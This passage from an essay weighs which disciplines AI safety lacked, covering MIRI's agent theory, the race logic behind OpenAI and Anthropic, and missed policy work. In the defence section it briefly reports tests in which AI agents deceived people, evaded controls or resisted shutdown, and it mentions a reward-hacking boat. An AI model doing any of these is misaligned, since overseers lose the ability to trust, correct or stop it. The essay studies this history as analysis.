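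The review by Bareis and colleagues favours takeover scenarios because they searched for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "existential risk". They also left out the preprints, books and forums where much of the debate happens, and they searched before *Gradual Disempowerment* and the exchange in PNAS were published. Unstated assumptions can also be right. For example, a 2024 paper that took for granted that AI would keep growing more capable has so far been correct, even if it didn't discuss chips.

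### Six candidates for a missing field

The evidence for particular gaps is mostly indirect. It is strongest for the sociology of work and for scholarship from outside Europe and North America, and weakest for ecology and history.

**Community ecology** is the study of how species that live together affect one another. None of these studies gives a figure for ecologists. Biologists have entered the debate, but *Evolvable AI* came from researchers in evolutionary biology and AI, not ecology. Writers on AI now borrow the ideas of mutualism, monoculture and invasive species, though often only as comparisons. Ecologists would be most useful in research on many interacting AI systems, but that field is tiny. Silva and Oduro found only 19 papers on multi-agent safety among the 2,182. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of the field's leaders, a member of the group that works on multi-agent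 and political questions admitted that the group was not yet very well defined.

AI safety research includes a little anthropology. Kulveit and colleagues used evolutionary anthropology to explain how AI might change culture, and one of the 81 papers in the review is by Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies stories about an AI apocalypse. Ahmed's study is an ethnography, a close description of a group's habits and beliefs. But both Singler and Ahmed study people who talk about AI risk. Long fieldwork in an office or hospital where AI agents do much of the work would be more useful for judging whether people are losing influence. Going by Silva and Oduro's figures, safety research includes very little of it, if any.

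The literature contains many historical examples, from the spread of farming to the treaty on CFCs. **History** as a discipline also involves working through archives and asking whether a convenient example was typical. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 papers on existential risk and judged that they disregarded lessons from history. There is no count of the historians involved, but economists, philosophers and computer scientists have made most of the historical arguments in this debate.

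The **sociology of work** studies how people organise jobs, skills and bargaining power. It has a small place in AI ethics, where Silva and Oduro counted 58 papers on labour and the people who prepare data, or 1.4% of the total. They have no equivalent figure for safety, because they drew their 19 categories of safety research from the field's own agendas, and none of the categories concerns labour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found much more about working conditions in ethics research than in safety research. This gap is odd because gradual disempowerment depends on workers losing the power to strike. Safety researchers now discuss that idea, but few people who study strikes have joined the field.

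**Comparative politics** is the study of why different countries' political systems develop differently. Political scientists such as Dafoe have worked on AI risk for years, mostly on relations between states and on the governance of AI. At least one major debate, over whether governments that no longer need taxpayers will neglect their citizens, comes straight from comparative politics. Silva and Oduro found 21 safety papers on policy and governance, but political scientists seldom publish at machine learning conferences, so this count is a poor measure of how many are involved.

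91% of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed lived in North America or Europe. Silva and Oduro found 42 ethics papers, about 1%, on the Global South or the legacy of colonialism. That figure counts papers by subject, wherever their authors work, so it would leave out a paper on interpretability from Beijing. Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have government institutes for AI safety, and Chinese companies build many of the best open-weight models, so people from outside the West are less scarce than these samples suggest. Their ideas may be scarcer, since Bareis and colleagues found no paper that took China's or Africa's own visions of AI as a starting point, although they read only papers in English.

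### Social scientists who study the models

Few social scientists study what the most capable models can do, and this gap gets less attention than the opposite one. Much of the social science in this area examines the researchers. Ahmed and colleagues observed a community, and Bo and colleagues asked experts about their methods. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a science and technology studies team at University College London. This work is useful, but nobody can learn from it whether an AI agent will deceive its supervisor.

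The studies don't count these social scientists directly and offer only indirect evidence. In Silva and Oduro's sample, only 2.2% of the ethics papers analysed a model's internals and 3.5% tested attacks, though many ethics authors are computer scientists too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers never mentioned AI safety and 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics.

Exceptions such as Evans, the sociologist who found something like a debate inside the reasoning of language models, show what the combination can produce. They are hard to imitate because companies control access to their best models and the social sciences publish slowly. It is not unusual for a study to take 18 months to go from experiment to journal. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which implies a 32-fold increase in that time. A careful paper about what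 AI cannot do may therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

Safety researchers could help by sharing access and results. But one social researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues thought social scientists should also approach safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.

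## What the missing disciplines cost

Few ecologists, historians or sociologists of work have taken part in AI safety, but that alone does not show that their absence did any harm. Anyone claiming harm should show that somebody had published the missing insight in time for others to use it, that it would plausibly have changed a decision, and that something went worse without it.

The first condition guards against hindsight, since a writer in 2008 can't be blamed for ignoring a biology article published in 2026. The second is harder to meet than it looks, because people often know an argument and reject it. The third depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. If a claim has an 80% chance of meeting the first condition, and then a 50% chance of meeting each of the others, it has a 20% chance of meeting all three.

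A harm also counts as a cost of a missing discipline only if the discipline's absence caused it. The early writers made some of their choices because of their values, their politics or a shortage of money, and working with a sociologist might not have changed those choices.

### Research on an ideal agent

Critics often say that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent too long on the theory of a single perfectly rational agent. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, divides its history into phases in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*. The founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They turned to the dangers around 2003 and spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community. The theory of agents was the main focus from 2013 until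 2017, when a programme with more engineering replaced it.

Agent theory was therefore MIRI's main work for about four years. The change was abrupt in 2013, when the institute produced roughly as much public research on "Friendly AI" as in all earlier years combined, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*.

One of the main problems concerned an AI that will build its own successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the first AI has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, makes this difficult. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. An AI of this kind can fully trust only a successor that reasons with a weaker system, so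 each generation would be weaker than the last.

This problem does not involve markets, rivals or institutions. MIRI's researchers did study one social situation, the prisoner's dilemma, but the players were programs that could read each other's code.

MIRI (2013) explained that it preferred mathematics to "strategic research" on how AI might develop and what people could do about it, because strategic research tends to be interdisciplinary and speculative and relies on assumptions that outsiders may reject. A mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without agreeing that it matters. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, commented on one draft within hours of it appearing on MIRI's blog. Choosing mathematics was sensible for a small organisation that wanted academic attention, but it also meant that most of the new people MIRI attracted were mathematicians.

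MIRI's best-known admission of failure concerns a different programme, begun in 2017, which looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's models. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or the way MIRI had gone about it. Work on agent theory continued, and some of it questioned the earlier picture of agents. Scott Garrabrant, for example, developed a framework in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation.

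Other researchers have been harsher about the theory. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract arguments, mainly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Two criticised MIRI's use of idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical construction that would need unlimited computing power. Evan Hubinger defended the early work, saying that nobody then had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on. McLean invited people from MIRI, but none was available, so the interviews are mostly one-sided.

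The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon had published his account of bounded rationality in 1955, arguing that real decision-makers have limited time and information and settle for options that are good enough. That meets the first condition. But MIRI had already heard a more direct objection in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, discussed its plans with three critics. One of them, the computer science student Jacob Steinhardt, argued that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. MIRI (2014) published a summary in which Yudkowsky disagreed.

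MIRI therefore probably spent several years on research that has had little practical use so far (moderate confidence). There is little reason to think an ecologist or a sociologist would have prevented this, because the discipline it undervalued was machine learning, whose researchers were already part of the discussion.

### The wish to get there first

At the same meeting, Yudkowsky summed up MIRI's mission as "just go do it". In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, he explains that he had little hope of handing useful results to a careless project that was about to finish. He wanted the first powerful AI to come from people who had worked on safety from the beginning, whether or not they worked at MIRI. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, was another of the critics present. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021.

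This idea follows naturally from the belief that the first project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the winner takes everything, both careful people and people who wrongly believe they are careful have a reason to enter the race.

There is little evidence that it influenced DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder. Legg took the danger seriously. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his estimate that the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". But that does not show that he founded a company to reach human-level AI before someone worse did. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game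 designer, had long wanted to understand intelligence for its own sake.

OpenAI is much better documented, because its founders' emails became public after Elon Musk sued the company. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong. A month later Altman proposed to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he called the safest version of the future. He also planned to require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI published.

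Fear of a single winner recurs in the later messages. In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", a competitor's description, not Hassabis's own. A month later Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested that many agents with similar abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. *OpenAI email archives* records that in 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk the aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) They objected that his preferred structure might give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", ABC News reported in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*.

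Musk also testified about a conversation with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he said would not mind if AI wiped out humanity as long as AI survived. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) describes such talks as part of the motivation for OpenAI. In another account, quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win. This is the optimism about evolution that Bostrom attacked in 2004, and any evolutionary biologist could have challenged it. These accounts of Page's views come from a dispute in which Musk had a strong interest.

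No court has decided what the founders' motives were. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The law scholars Murray and Andhov point out in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026) that the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its founding mission.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough about safety, according to McLean. But Amodei had also pushed OpenAI to move faster. henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* quotes an account in which Amodei saw larger language models as the quickest route to AGI and wanted to train one on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps. Anthropic was privately testing a version of its chatbot Claude before OpenAI released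 ChatGPT, but did not release it first. That restraint is evidence that its founders wanted more than to win, although Anthropic has since competed with the leading AI companies.

Money is the obvious rival explanation, but it probably mattered less in 2015 than later, when training costs rose. OpenAI began as a non-profit without shareholders. It first offered its researchers salaries of $175,000 and added $100,000 the day after the launch, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, so some early staff evidently gave up a great deal of money. Brockman's shares in OpenAI were worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026), but that figure is poor evidence about motives in 2015. Musk later told his colleagues that OpenAI could hope to rival Google only by merging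 with his car company Tesla, as Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports.

Yudkowsky and Soares think optimism, status and familiarity with the danger explain more than money does. They say that some people in 2015 believed aligning superintelligence would be really hard, but none of them founded OpenAI. They are not neutral, since they had tried and failed to persuade several of the founders.

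The missing insight was already in print. The political scientist Robert Jervis had published a classic analysis of the security dilemma in 1978, and Hanson had warned in 2008 that people who expect one winner may start the race they fear. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* even advised against publicising the idea of an arms race too widely, because doing so might make one more likely.

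It is much less clear that the insight would have changed anyone's mind. In January 2016 a correspondent told Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger, and sent him an essay by Scott Alexander. Sutskever replied that the company could share less as it got closer to building AI, but he didn't address whether another competitor would speed everyone up. A scholar of arms control might have raised that question and challenged Altman's belief that nobody could stop AI. But Altman and Musk already distrusted Google, and people who think a race has begun can easily dismiss a warning about races.

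It is unclear how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. In 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", according to the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), though this may partly have been a taunt at a critic. Five of McLean's 17 interviewees thought it was probably bad that the three companies existed. Another thought OpenAI had done some good because ChatGPT showed the public and politicians what was coming. Google and Facebook were already paying AI researchers huge salaries before OpenAI existed, and Google's researchers invented the transformer, so there would have been a race anyway.

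The belief that the first project to build powerful AI would be decisive very probably helped to create OpenAI. It probably influenced Anthropic too, but the case that it influenced DeepMind is weak. We can be moderately confident that these companies made powerful AI arrive sooner, but we should have little confidence that political scientists could have prevented this.

### Policy that came late

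The early writers' interest in one rogue system may have left them too little time to study competition between companies, lost jobs and concentrated power. MIRI's decisions fit this criticism. It published four strategic or expository papers in 2013, according to its *2013 in review* (2014), but in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) it decided to do less strategy and outreach. It left most of this work to other institutes, including those at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT. This division of labour would have caused no harm if the other institutes had covered the whole subject.

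Allan Dafoe published a research agenda on AI governance at Bostrom's institute in 2018. But Kulveit and colleagues applied Tilly's argument about rulers who need their subjects to AI only in 2025, although Tilly had published it by 1990. Three of McLean's interviewees said that the AI safety community had long underestimated governments and the public. One blamed a general distrust of governments, and another suspected that people preferred technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. Both explanations involve temperament and politics as much as training.

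The belief in a race also discouraged attempts to slow AI down. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the usual objection that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies, letting others reach advanced AI first. Historians of arms control could have supplied cases in which rivals limited a technology and cases in which they cheated. *Against racing to AGI* has since questioned whether the winner could completely dominate everyone else. If not, slowing down is less risky than the objection assumes.

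In 2023, MIRI changed its mind and began to put policy and communication ahead of research. Bourgon writes that policymakers and the public were more receptive than it had expected. In the 2013 conversation, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, had said it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky had said it was hard. A survey researcher could have tested these claims for a few thousand dollars, although opinions from before ChatGPT might have been a poor guide to opinions after it.

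None of this proves that laws came late. Labour economists and competition lawyers could study AI without MIRI, and some worked close to AI risk researchers. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, at the same Oxford school that housed Bostrom's institute, published a widely read estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

Critics reply that money and access matter as well as research. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety at $336 million. It also describes a fellow funded by the foundation who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich then helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The fellow's placement shows access, but it does not show that this access caused a law on jobs or discrimination to fail.

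Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk from AI did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms. Legislators have less time than survey respondents, so the two issues might still compete for their attention.

The focus on a rogue system probably delayed the AI risk field's work on labour and concentrated power by perhaps five to ten years. This is the clearest example of missing disciplines setting back research, because the relevant books were already available and their authors' colleagues could have explained them. Confidence in this delay should be moderate to high, but confidence that the focus also delayed legislation should be low.

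### Lost allies

Eight of McLean's interviewees thought the field was too insular. Two regretted the field's quarrel with AI ethics, because both groups want independent audits and tests before companies release a system. McLean compares the two groups to environmentalists who care about birds and environmentalists who care about sea levels, who have more in common with each other than with an oil company.

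Steinhardt had suggested a more welcoming approach in January 2014, when he told Muehlhauser that the cultural distance between MIRI and other researchers might be a bigger problem than the difficulty of MIRI's arguments. According to the notes that MIRI (2014) published, he would have started with poorly engineered software and society's growing reliance on it. Muehlhauser had already drafted something similar. Two years later Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used ordinary machine learning examples such as a cleaning robot. Many researchers who had no interest in superintelligence read it and took up its problems.

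That success brought in more computer scientists. Social scientists had to be drawn in differently, and one obstacle was moral. Bostrom had calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. By that calculation, no present injustice matters as much. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that real dialogue is impossible while people reason this way. They overstate the problem, because many people fear AI without relying on such calculations, but it is easy to see why someone who studies discrimination would feel unwelcome.

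The other obstacle was how the field's behaviour looked to outsiders. Richard Ngo, one of McLean's interviewees, pointed out that AI safety groups raise money, seek influence in companies and governments, and keep some research secret. They may have good reasons, but people who only wanted power would do much the same. Ngo's remedy was to be open and explain the risks in terms anyone can check. That would not have surprised political sociologists, who have long studied how organisations earn legitimacy. Soares saw part of the problem when he became MIRI's director and, writing as So8res, promised more engagement with mainstream academia.

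The hostility was mutual, though ethics papers attack safety research more often than safety papers attack ethics research. Trust also suffered for reasons unrelated to academic disciplines. For example, Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, went to prison for fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

A lack of allies matters most when legislators vote, and the damage there looks limited. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Child-safety groups, musicians, state officials and AI safety groups had campaigned against the moratorium. People who disagree about superintelligence can evidently work together on a specific bill. The field very probably lost researchers and goodwill because of the split during the 2010s, but the evidence that it changed a major political outcome is weak.

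### In defence of the early writers

The early writers were right to take superhuman AI seriously when most other fields ignored it, and a broader group might have dropped the subject. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers, convened by their professional association, reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion. As late as 2015 the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

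In tests during 2025 and 2026, AI agents sometimes deceived people, evaded controls or resisted shutdown while pursuing a goal, much as the early writers had predicted. The cause is still open to dispute. Jamie Bernardi suggested to McLean that an AI that seeks power may have learned to do so from human writing, whereas Omohundro had expected it to work out the advantages of power for itself. The two causes call for different remedies.

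The 2013 conversation allows a fairer comparison than most because MIRI recorded what each side thought, and neither side's training made it right about everything. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that maximised the number of smiling faces instead of human happiness. Steinhardt and Amodei found that kind of failure implausible, but three years later Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's report on a much milder case, the boat that collected points without finishing its race. Yudkowsky also thought it would be really hard to build a system that simply answers questions, while his critics found it relatively plausible. Chatbots have largely vindicated the critics.

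The origin of an argument does not show that it is false. The statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. His habit was a good reason to check his reasoning, but it took long studies of smokers and non-smokers to show that he was wrong. Similarly, the Extropians' libertarian politics are a reason to look hard at their claims about expansion, but those claims must still be judged on evidence about growth, distance and defence.

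### Forecasts that other fields got wrong

The missing disciplines would have brought their own mistakes. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at MIT, used a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources. It is the best-known warning that growth must end, and a critic of the Extropians in the 1990s would almost certainly have mentioned it.

The book included a table of how long known reserves would last. If reserves would last *S* years at the current rate of use, and use grows by a fraction *r* each year, they run out after

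ln(1 + *rS*) / *r* years.

For oil, *S* was 31 years and *r* was 3.9%, which gives about 20 years. Even five times as much oil would have lasted only 50 years, until about 2020. But known oil reserves are now more than three times the book's figure, because companies found more oil and learned to extract it from more places. Demand also grew more slowly after prices rose in 1973. More had expected the price system to work roughly this way.

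But the table was not the book's main forecast. In the model's standard run, industrial output peaks in the early 21st century and population falls later, after growth has used up too many resources. Graham Turner reported in 2008 that 30 years of data had followed this run quite closely. Gaya Herrington found in 2021 that the data better matched two other runs, one that assumes more resources and one that assumes rapid technical progress. The runs are similar until about now, so a good match with past data is weak evidence of which one the world is following.

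Ecologists had a worse record on shorter forecasts. Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In 1980 he and two colleagues bet the economist Julian Simon, whose book More later recommended, that five metals would rise in price over ten years. All five fell in price after adjustment for inflation, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was also lucky, since he would have lost in most other ten-year periods of the twentieth century. But in 1990 a free-market enthusiast had good reason to trust Simon over a biologist like Ehrlich.

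Artificial life disappointed its founders in another way. Ray hoped that digital organisms would produce something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. His first system, Tierra, produced parasites early on, but then less and less that was new. A later version that ran across many computers on the internet also did not keep growing in complexity as he had hoped. Researchers still do not know how to make artificial evolution open-ended. Farmer and Belin's forecast could still come true, because in 1991 they expected a new class of organisms within 50 to 100 years.

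If the early writers on AI risk had followed this field closely, they might have spent the 2000s watching for programs that reproduced outside controlled settings. But the systems that mattered came from engineers who trained neural networks on human text. Evolutionary biology became more useful only later.

Social scientists have no better claim to foresight. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and found that the average expert barely did better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. That gives the critics some support, because a field with more disciplines has more ideas to draw on, though that helps only if its members are willing to use them.
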